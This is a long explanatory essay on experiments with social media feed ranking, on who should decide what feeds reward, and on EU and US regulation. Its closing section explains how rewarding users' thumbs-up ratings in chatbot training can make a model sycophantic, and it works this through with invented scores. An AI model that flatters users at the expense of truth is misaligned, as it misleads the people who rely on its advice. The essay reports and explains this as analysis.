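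Switching the ranking on moved some political opinions to the right. Among people who began with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% against 33.4%). Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of it.

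Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back. The sample for that test was three times as large, so a lack of participants can't explain the difference.

Switching the ranking on or off did not change affective polarization. On a measure that combined it with party loyalty, the estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations for switching the ranking on and 0.002 for switching it off. People can evidently change their minds about a war or a court case without liking the other party more or less.

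Gauthier and colleagues attribute the unequal effects to the accounts people followed, which stay followed when someone turns the ranking off. The ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. The chronological feeds these people would have had, which contain only posts from followed accounts, contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

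People who chose a chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than those who kept the default. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for personality. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that a ranking built for engagement promotes whatever political content is already prominent, so elsewhere it might push people to the left.

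### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a feed between ranked and chronological order changes hundreds of things at once. Piccardi and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in *Science* in November 2025, used a browser extension to change only the position of hostile political posts on X, without the company's help. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen (2025) consider this method a possible answer to the long-standing problem that platforms rarely cooperate with such experiments and can make the results obsolete by changing their software.

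A language model checked each political post for the eight antidemocratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the experiment, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, took part in one of two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics. Each experiment had its own comparison group, whose feeds kept their original order. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the first three days served as a baseline.

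| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth, while scrolling | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Each next-day result is only just statistically significant. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. But the two experiments used different people, and their effects went in opposite directions, as predicted. If hostile posts had no effect on warmth, two results this large in the predicted directions would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

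The emotional effects did not last. After the experiment, the treatment groups reported no more or less anger and sadness over the previous week than the comparison groups. Most participants noticed nothing unusual about their feeds, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Engagement, which a company would look at first, did not change significantly, but the estimates are not entirely reassuring. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted less than their comparison group (0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74%), and people shown more hostile posts reposted more than theirs (1.07%, compared with 0.52%). Likes followed the same pattern. The sample was too small to tell whether these differences were due to chance.

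### Five feeds for six months

Piccardi and colleagues tested one change on one platform for a week. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested five feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the new feeds or to a control group whose feeds kept the platforms' own order. Three of the new feeds came from an academic competition, and the researchers chose the other two.

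- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if Google's Perspective classifiers gave them high scores for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same scores but subtracted points for insults, threats, moral outrage, stereotyping and similar qualities.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts with ones that contradicted political stereotypes. A report that Texas produced more solar energy than California would qualify.
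- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, a quarter of them left-leaning, half moderate and a quarter right-leaning. It matched them to topics that already appeared in the user's feed, and they made up at most 15% of the posts.

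The two Perspective feeds only changed the order of posts, but they changed it a lot. A typical post moved by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. The other three feeds brought in posts that the platform had not selected.

Participants answered surveys when they signed up, in the week before the November election, and in the week before the January inauguration. The researchers compared each person's change with the control group's change over the same period.

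### What happened to polarization and trust

Across all five feeds, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The measure combines feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometers alone, the gap between the two parties' ratings narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from around 40. Stray and colleagues equate this with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in polarization.

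The gap narrowed because people warmed toward the other party (by 0.025 standard deviations) and cooled toward their own by about as much (0.028), so only about half of the change fits the goal of helping people like one another more.

Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 degrees measures only warmth toward the other party, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.5 degrees in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which cites the two numbers as a sign that the results replicate. The Challenge's result for warmth toward the other party alone was 0.025 standard deviations, which is probably less than one degree and was not statistically significant by itself.

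General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. If this result is right, it is the Challenge's best evidence that how people see one another improved, because trust in people can rise without anyone thinking less of one group. The result is in some doubt because 0 on the survey's scale meant that most people can be trusted and 100 meant that you can't be too careful. The researchers presumably reversed the scale before the analysis, but their supplement doesn't describe this step, and if they didn't reverse it, the result would mean that trust fell.

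### How the five feeds compare

The table gives each feed's effect compared with the control group. Bold results are statistically significant at the 5% level. The first three columns are in standard deviations. "Experience" is the merged Neely index, where a negative number means worse reported experiences. The last three columns are in minutes a day on a computer.

| Feed | Polarization | Trust | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
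|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | 0.025 | −0.025 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | **0.097** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | 0.041 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | 0.068 | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | 0.078 | −0.010 | 0.06 | **−0.51** | 0.01 |

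The feed that promoted good qualities and demoted bad ones had the best results overall. It reduced polarization and raised trust, and people did not report measurably worse experiences. The feed that only promoted good qualities had smaller effects on every measure of attitudes. This fits the idea that a ranking needs both promotion and demotion, but the difference between the two feeds could be due to chance.

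Add News reduced polarization just as much, but people reported worse experiences with it, perhaps because reading more news in the weeks around an election is unpleasant. It also did not improve people's knowledge of the news, which was its main goal.

Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization and was the only feed to reduce time on X. That is a disappointing result for bridging, though the feed tested a weak form of it. The feed used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to guess what both sides would value, rather than votes from members of both parties. The researchers did not systematically check these guesses against real people's judgments.

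### Time on the platforms

Stray and colleagues report that the new feeds cut active time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day (about 7%) and on Reddit by 12 seconds (about 11%), but raised it on X by about 19 seconds (about 11%). Participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. The organisers say they don't know why the platforms differ.

On X, at least four of the five feeds seem to have held people's attention slightly better than the platform's own ranking. This increase matters because companies often assume that no other ranking could do better than their present one.

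However, the overall figures for time probably cover only two of the five feeds. They match the figures for the two Perspective feeds alone to within a thousandth of a minute. The likely cause is the statistical model for daily use, which compares people only with others who joined at the same time and are equally far into the experiment. The other three feeds started about a month later, so almost nobody in the control group matched their users. A simple average of the five separate results gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes a day on X, and losses of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. Total time falls by about seven seconds a day. It's still fair to say that the feeds reduced time on the platforms only slightly, but the gain on X depends heavily on which feed a company chooses.

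### What did not change

The feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between the parties, support for partisan violence, or people's guesses about how much violence their opponents would support. Short questions in the feeds, including one about warmth toward the other party, also showed no effects, but few people answered them.

The researchers also recorded 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote during the experiment, but they had not analysed the text when they published their results. We don't yet know whether the Challenge's feeds led people to treat one another better, for example by writing kinder replies or fewer hostile ones.

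### How much weight the results can bear

Stray and colleagues registered ten primary outcomes in advance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A common but strict correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which sets the limit here at 0.5%. The fall in polarization, the experiment's main benefit, does not meet that limit, because a result at least that large would occur about 2% of the time if the feeds had no effect. The evidence is stronger for the main drawback, a decline in reported experiences, where the figure is about 0.2% and meets the limit.

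The correction is harsh, and the researchers registered the outcomes in advance, so they could not pick a favourable one afterwards. But other results also suggest that the finding is fragile. The 1.5-degree narrowing on the thermometers is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 degrees to just about zero. Among people who did not use X at all before the new feeds began, polarization fell by 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. Leaving out only the people who used X for more than five minutes a week did not change the original estimate.

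Combining the five feeds gave the researchers enough people to detect a small effect. The combined result shows only whether feeds designed by experts can reduce polarization at all, not which one a platform should choose. All five estimates point in the same direction, which the organisers find encouraging, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all five feeds were compared with the same control group. If people in that group became slightly more polarized for some other reason, all five feeds would look better.

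Many people also dropped out. Of roughly 17,000 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Of these, 53% answered at least one later survey, and 3,739 completed the last one. People with the new feeds were no more likely to drop out than people in the control group, so dropout probably did not create the effect. But people who stayed for months in return for a few dollars may respond to a feed differently from those who left.

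Google's subsidiary Jigsaw provided some of the funding. Jigsaw makes the Perspective classifiers, and its staff helped build two of the feeds, including the one that did best overall. The researchers declare no competing interests, and random assignment and advance registration limit how much a funder's preferences could affect the results. Replication by an independent team would still be useful.

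### Would the effect grow if a whole platform changed?

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. One-off exercises to reduce polarization, such as a conversation or a short film, lower it by 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But those effects tend to fade, and someone has to persuade people to take part, whereas a platform could change its ranking for everyone at once and leave it changed. Stray and colleagues give three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform did so.

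The first reason is that the extension did not change feeds on phones. Suppose participants did half their scrolling on a computer and the effect grows in proportion to exposure. Covering their phones as well would then double the narrowing from 1.5 degrees to 3, though it would presumably double the worse experiences too. This is the most convincing of the three reasons because it requires only more of the same treatment.

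The researchers also expect people to influence one another. Someone who becomes less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, so her friends see fewer too. In the experiment, most of a participant's friends still had ordinary feeds. The Challenge did not measure this influence, and its feeds have not yet been shown to change what people post, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

Finally, journalists and politicians might write more constructively if everyone's feed rewarded it. They might equally learn to express contempt politely enough to get past the classifiers, and then the effect would shrink.

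A real platform could also lose users. The Challenge paid its participants, but ordinary users can leave if they find their feeds less rewarding. A company would therefore want to know whether the decline in reported experiences comes from the goal itself or from clumsy execution. The organisers admit that they had no proper cycle of testing the feeds with users and improving them, as an ordinary product would, so some of the decline may be avoidable.

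The effect might also weaken over time. The organisers call the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and argue that six months was long enough for the novelty to wear off. But three of the feeds had run for only about three and a half months by the final survey, and for even less time on Facebook. The researchers did not survey people after switching the feeds off. Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that would let people on Bluesky and related apps use such feeds for as long as they like. GreenEarth could show whether the effects last on people's phones, but only for those who choose such a feed.

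### Why some experiments found an effect and others did not

The results of these experiments are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is more than four times the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Piccardi and colleagues' effect of 2 degrees would be about 0.08 standard deviations, also below that limit. Even if the Meta treatment had worked as well as either of these, Nyhan and colleagues might well have reported no measurable effect.

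The experiments also differed in what they changed. Meta's altered the order of posts, the number of reshares or the political side of the sources, none of which is a good measure of hostility. The chronological feed showed Facebook users fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and the two changes may have cancelled out. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by what they expressed, as did four of the Challenge's five feeds.

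Exposure also differed a great deal. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, and it averaged 32% of what participants saw. The researchers told them to use X only in a web browser, where they kept it open for an average of 44 minutes a day. In the Challenge, participants averaged about 3 minutes a day on X, and half of those with X data had averaged less than 15 seconds a day before the new feeds began. The Challenge's smaller effect is therefore not surprising, even though the Challenge lasted much longer.

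A smaller change in exposure may also explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarization. In early 2023, Twitter's ranked feed contained about three more hostile tweets per hundred than the chronological one, whereas the experiment that pushed hostile posts down removed about ten per hundred. But in the other half of that experiment, adding only two or three hostile posts per hundred cooled people's feelings toward the other party as much as removing ten warmed them. The added posts all matched the reader's own politics, while X's ranking promotes a mixture, and attacks from one's own side may do more to make the other party seem contemptible. The confidence intervals are also wide, so the similar size of the two effects may be a coincidence.

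Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting changes in whom people follow explain why Meta's chronological feed had no political effects. This is plausible for opinions about policy, but it can't explain the results on affective polarization, because on X people's feelings about the parties did not change even when they switched the ranking on. Those feelings may be harder to change in a few weeks than views on current events.

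A large cut in hostile political posts seems likely to make heavy users of X slightly warmer toward their political opponents, by perhaps two degrees, at least for a few days. It's less certain that any of the Challenge's feeds does this over several months. On Facebook, Instagram and X, replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one has shown no effect on these feelings.

### Trying feeds on simulated users first

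Experiments like the Challenge are expensive. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on recruitment alone, contacted over 250,000 people, and for a few weeks used nearly all the capacity of the American market research industry. If researchers could rule out weak designs beforehand, they could spend that money on the promising ones.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* used simulated users to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. GPT-4o-mini played 13,835 users, each with an age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps, a simulated user received 40 real posts from X and could like, repost or comment on them or follow their authors. One group had unmodified feeds. The others had news posts added: two at random positions, four at random positions, two near the top, or two that seemed to come from celebrities.

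News accounted for 1.1% of all actions in the unmodified feeds. The share rose to 7.6% with two added posts, 12.0% with four and 15.0% with the celebrity names. With two posts near the top, it rose to 40.8%.

The researchers checked part of this against an experiment that gave real people more news recommendations on YouTube. Each percentage point of news added to the recommendations raised the share of news in what people watched by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the corresponding increases in the share of actions were 1.33 and 1.11 points. The agreement is encouraging, but watching videos differs from liking posts, and the check covered only the feeds with news at random positions.

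The result for posts near the top is the most striking but also the least reliable. In the unmodified feeds, 70% of all actions were on the first three posts, whatever they were about. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give too much weight to the beginning.

The simulation also did not measure how users felt about anyone. In the Challenge, adding news reduced polarization but gave people worse experiences, and researchers could not have seen either effect by counting likes and reposts. Before researchers use simulated users to choose feeds that increase warmth or trust, they need to check that the simulated users' answers change in the same way as real people's. They could start by running the Challenge's five feeds on simulated users and comparing the results with those from the 9,386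 real users.

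## Who should decide which human traits a feed rewards?

Experiments can show whether a feed makes people warmer toward their opponents, but not whether a platform should pursue warmth. For example, someone in a city that closed its night shelter in January might post, "Two people froze to death because the mayor wanted to save money. She should be ashamed, and so should everyone who voted with her. Throw them out in May." The post is harsh and may be unfair to the mayor, but a democracy needs people to be free to write it. Some of the rankings tested so far would push it down. One of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's feeds penalized moral outrage, which the post expresses, and a bridging feed would give it little credit because the mayor's supporters won't like it.

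### Whose idea of "best"?

Anyone who ranks posts by good qualities has to choose between values that people reasonably dispute. A designer who puts compassion first might demote the shelter post for its tone, while another who admires civic courage would promote it. Designers may also share a political outlook without noticing. Six of the seven people who labelled comments for Schmer-Galunder and colleagues called themselves liberal, and a conservative could fairly ask why those labellers' idea of respect should determine the order of posts in her feed.

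The usual reply is that every feed rewards something, so no ranking is neutral. Even a chronological feed rewards frequent posters, as Ovadya points out in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). Suppose a user follows 50 accounts. If 49 post once a day and the other posts 51 times, that one account fills 51% of her feed. Ovadya adds that in Kenya, India and Brazil, messaging services such as WhatsApp, which show messages chronologically, seem to have many of the same problems as engagement-based networks.

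Other simple rules have the same problem. Random order also favours frequent posters, because each post is another chance to be seen. A limit of one post per account would favour people who run several accounts.

The reply is correct that no ranking is neutral. A platform can't escape responsibility by adopting a simple rule, and people who defend today's rankings must justify them just as much as people who want to replace them. But the reply doesn't favour any particular goal, and a company that wanted to promote obedience could make the same argument. Similarly, a town has to set some speed limit on its main street, but that isn't a reason to choose 20 miles an hour over 30.

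Rankings also differ in how much discretion they give their operators. Anyone can check a chronological feed by looking at the times on the posts, and the operator can't quietly use it to demote the shelter post. A compassion classifier is much harder to check, so a platform that wants to use one needs to justify it, for instance by showing that informed users choose it or that opposing groups accept it.

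### Changing feelings without telling people

Most participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues noticed nothing unusual about their feeds, although the changes affected their anger and their warmth toward the other party. They had volunteered for a study, but a platform that did the same to everyone would be influencing people's feelings in a way they could neither see nor argue with. It would be fair to call that manipulation even if the purpose were good, just as a doctor wrongs a patient by slipping her a useful drug without asking.

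Engagement-based feeds also change users' feelings, and few users know how, but that doesn't excuse a new feed that does the same. A better reply is to end the secrecy, which would take more than a sentence buried in the terms of service. The platform could state what it promotes, show users why a post ranks where it does, and let them switch the ranking off. It could also test whether people accept the influence by telling them exactly what the ranking does and counting how many keep it.

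Facebook's decision to stop giving extra points for angry reactions is easier to defend than inserting posts chosen to soften a user's view of her opponents. Facebook was removing a pressure it had created, whereas inserting such posts adds a new one and so needs clearer consent.

### Anger that serves justice

*The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* aims to reduce destructive conflict, but it acknowledges that conflict is part of how societies improve and is sometimes necessary for justice. The American civil rights movement could not have ended segregation without angering many people who were comfortable with it. The campaign might well have looked like a failure in a survey of warmth between groups in Alabama in 1963.

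Bridging can make this worse. If a post needs approval from both sides, the side that benefits from the status quo can veto it. The mayor's supporters could keep the shelter post out of other people's feeds by not liking it.

The best reply is that a feed could demote contempt but not moral outrage, which would spare the shelter post. This answers much of the objection, but people who have suffered a wrong may be the least inclined to phrase their complaint carefully, so some justified anger would still be demoted. It is less clear how much that would hurt a cause, since outrage helped petitions spread on X but did not always bring signatures.

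### Harmony as a tool against dissent

A system that demotes "divisive" posts would be useful to a government that faces protests. In Myanmar, the military groups that had used Facebook to stir up violence later restricted it to prevent opposition to their coup. People can see when a website is blocked, but a writer whose posts lose half their readers may never find out. A minister who wanted the shelter deaths forgotten would only need to persuade the platform that talk of them was inflaming the public.

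Platforms have had this power ever since they began ranking posts, and they still have it if they keep an engagement formula. But a goal of harmony would give them a respectable excuse to use it, along with a classifier for doing so. Published weights, outside audits and notices to users whose posts are demoted would all make abuse harder. These safeguards are incomplete even now. X, for instance, publishes its weights, but outsiders can't confirm that it runs the published code. The safeguards would do very little in a country where the government controls the auditors and the courts, so a chronological feed may be the safer choice there, despite its faults.

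Vote-based bridging is somewhat harder to abuse than a classifier because nobody has to define which opinions are divisive. It can still bury controversial topics without anyone intending it to.

### Making conflict constructive

The objections about anger and dissent apply most strongly to a feed that tries to remove conflict. Many researchers in this field have a different aim. In the interview *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021), Jonathan Stray, who later led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, discussed a paper on "conflict transformation", which means making conflict more constructive instead of suppressing it.

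The idea comes partly from peacebuilding. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* draws on Morton Deutsch, who observed in 1969 that destructive conflicts tend to expand and to continue after people have forgotten what started them. Each side relies more on threats and deception and less on persuasion, and its conciliatory members lose influence to its militant ones. John Paul Lederach and other peacebuilders see recurring conflicts as signs of deeper problems, including injustice, so they try to change how people fight about these problems without ending the argument.

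The political theorist Chantal Mouffe reaches a similar aim from democratic theory. In her "agonistic" democracy, political groups have goals that no amount of discussion will reconcile. Opponents should treat each other as adversaries, who fight to win but accept the other side's right to do the same. She contrasts this with antagonistic conflict, in which they treat each other as enemies to destroy.

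By this standard the shelter post is acceptable. It attacks a decision, blames the people who made it and asks voters to remove them at an election, where the mayor can defend herself. If its last sentence were "Anyone who supports her is scum", it would stop being about the shelter and tell readers that some of their neighbours don't deserve a hearing.

A platform can apply this standard without deciding whether the mayor was right. For example, it can stop rewarding posts for signals that could mean either approval or fury. Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from its formula for political posts, and angry reactions to civic content fell by more than half. Bullying and inaccurate information also fell. The fall in angry reactions is hard to interpret because the shelter post would attract many of them, and that anger would be justified.

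A bridging feed could also count "respect" instead of likes. In a laboratory experiment from 2017, people were more willing to press a "respect" button than a "like" button on content they disagreed with, so a post could do well among opponents who still intended to vote the other way. This would suit Mouffe's theory better than ordinary bridging does, because she thinks democracy needs a choice between real alternatives, and a feed that carried only what everybody likes would hide them.

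### The platform decides

The company that owns the feed now decides. It has the data, can test a change on millions of people, and can carry out a decision by editing a few numbers. Its main weakness as the decision-maker is that it answers to its owners, whom users can't vote out. X and Facebook have both changed their ranking weights without needing their users' agreement. A platform that adopted a prosocial goal this way could abandon it just as easily after a change of owner or a bad quarter.

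### Each user decides

A platform can let users decide by offering a menu of feeds, as Bluesky does, or sliders for different values. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and others advocate middleware, a proposal that would require platforms to let other companies rank posts for users. A church, newspaper or trade union could then offer a feed to its members or readers. Letting users choose answers the objections about contested values and manipulation better than any other arrangement, because each person knowingly picks the goal of their feed.

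Middleware's main weakness is that people who choose calmer feeds still have to live with politicians who benefit from other people's angry ones. Its supporters concede that it might "encourage a further splitting of the American polity", but they consider concentrated platform power the greater danger. Ovadya thinks society can address both problems.

Most people may also never use the menu. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, about three-quarters of the X users were already on the ranked feed at the start. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, asks whether users will use more control if they get it, and notes that in August 2025 European regulators were still seeking researchers to study how often people use such settings. Whoever sets the default will probably decide, for most users, which traits the feed rewards.

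### A citizens' assembly decides

Ovadya's own proposal is "platform democracy", in which the people affected by a platform decide together what its ranking should reward. One way to do this is a citizens' assembly, for which organisers draw members by lot to resemble the wider population. The members hear evidence, question experts and discuss the matter before voting on recommendations. They could read the shelter post and fifty others and decide which ones a feed should demote. Governments have begun to use related methods. California runs a public deliberation programme called Engaged California, and Harvard's Ash Center reports that a new law is meant to make it last.

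An assembly's main weakness is that a company can ignore its recommendations unless a contract or a law makes them binding. It is also unclear who should belong to the assembly for a network with users in nearly every country, since Kenyans may not want Californians to decide how much anger is acceptable in Kenyan politics.

A platform also needs a default until an assembly meets. Ovadya argues for bridging-based ranking, which is defensible but settles much of the question before anybody has voted.

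### The law decides: Europe

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating feeds. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four articles matter most here:

- Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their services create. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a reprint of this part of the law, lists harm to civic discourse, elections and mental well-being among them. The assessment must consider the design of the recommender system.
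- Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 38, also reprinted by Prighter, requires at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling, which here means predicting people's interests from their data.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain their ranking and to make any choice of feeds easy to reach.

None of these articles requires a company to reward compassion or any other trait. Article 34 also lists harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a company that ranked the shelter post lower to protect civic discourse might reduce one risk while creating another.

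In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, began to challenge how feeds work. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. TikTok called this an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. In July the Commission announced a similar finding against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), and suggested that Meta make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented".

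On 6 November the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. The more a user interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

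These findings are about health and compulsive use. Hostility between political groups would be harder to prove and more controversial to regulate. The findings are also preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), on a December case about scam advertisements, explains that a company may reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for failures of transparency such as a misleading blue checkmark, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

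In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that the law can handle disputed harms if regulators fail in clear cases. Her example of a clear case is X's chatbot Grok, which users prompted to make at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

The right to a feed without profiling has produced a more concrete result through a private lawsuit. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled that Facebook and Instagram made this feed hard to find and kept switching people back to the profiled one. It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of feed. Meta made the changes in January 2026, having argued in court that they would take six to twelve months. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the order in March. The court also raised the maximum penalty for non-compliance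 to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds. The order covers only the Netherlands, but in May Ireland's media regulator opened investigations into whether Meta steers people away from feeds without profiling (Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026)).

### The law decides: the United States

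American lawmakers have less power over feeds because the First Amendment restricts laws about speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which content to allow are protected expression, but it sent the cases back to lower courts without a final ruling. *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Florida case was still before a trial judge in June 2026.

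In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block SB 976, a state law that bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he distinguished moderation from personalisation. In his view, removing posts about self-harm expresses a moral judgement, but a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of what users seem to want. Facebook's vice president had used the same comparison in 2020 to defend the company. Here it helped the state, because a feed that only reflects users' preferences expresses no message that the First Amendment would protect.

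Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objects that the ruling protects blocking speech but not recommending it. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law infringes teenagers' right to receive other people's posts. Describing a feed like X's as a mirror is also too simple, because its engineers decide how much a reply counts. The ruling is an early one, made by a single judge, and it concerns children.

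If this reasoning survives, a state could restrict feeds that merely predict engagement, but a prosocial feed that promoted compassion would have a stronger claim to protection because it would express a moral judgement. A platform could then freely adopt such a feed, but a law requiring it to do so would probably fail.

Laws against particular harms face challenges too. In October 2026 the trade group NetChoice challenged an Arkansas law against algorithms that could "cause" users to harm themselves, buy drugs or become addicted to social media (MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026)). The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of ranking invites government control over information. This is the main weakness of deciding by law anywhere, since the mayor's allies could one day write the rules that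 decide who sees the shelter post.

### What would make a platform change

A company will resist a goal that costs it too much money, no matter who chooses it. The Belfer Center post concedes that moving away from engagement might hurt a platform's results, at least in the short run and especially if competitors keep rewarding sensational posts. The best commercial argument for the change is user retention, since some quality corrections at Facebook and YouTube benefited the companies in the long run. Ranking that rewards abuse less could also lower the cost of moderation and draw fewer complaints from governments.

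Advertisers could add to the pressure if they had figures they trusted. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* calls for public measures of conflict that outsiders have agreed on in advance. Advertisers could use these measures to compare networks and move their budgets. Without such measures, a social media company may expect criticism whatever it does and see no point in spending money on the problem.

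Fines help only if they are large and likely. Suppose a calmer feed would cost a company 1% of its turnover every year. Even the EU's maximum fine of 6% would justify switching only if the company expected to pay it at least once every six years.

A common rule could do more than a fine because it would also bind competitors. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people moved some of the time they saved to other social networks. No company wants to be the only one to lose that time. A standard that stopped every large platform from rewarding angry replies to political posts would work like fire regulations, which builders accept partly because their rivals must follow them too.

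## Do the lessons of social networks apply to chatbots?

A company that trains a chatbot such as ChatGPT has to choose what to reward, as a social network does when it ranks posts. Suppose a man skips his brother's wedding after a quarrel over money and asks a chatbot whether he was right. Taking his side will probably please him more at that moment than asking how his brother feels. If the company rewards answers that please users, the chatbot may become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters them at the expense of truth or good advice.

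### How ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes answers to prompts, and the training software scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each signal has a weight, much as each predicted action does in X's engagement-based ranking.

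Suppose that the man could get a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on accuracy and helpfulness, and users give such answers a thumbs-up half the time. The flattering answer scores only 0.5, but gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the thumbs-up has a weight of *w*, the totals are:

$$\text{candid: } 0.8 + 0.5w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.5 + 0.9w$$

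When users' ratings have a weight of 0.5, the candid answer scores 1.05 and the flattering one 0.95. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.40 to 1.30. The scores are equal at 0.75, so a company could make its chatbot more flattering just by giving users' ratings more weight.

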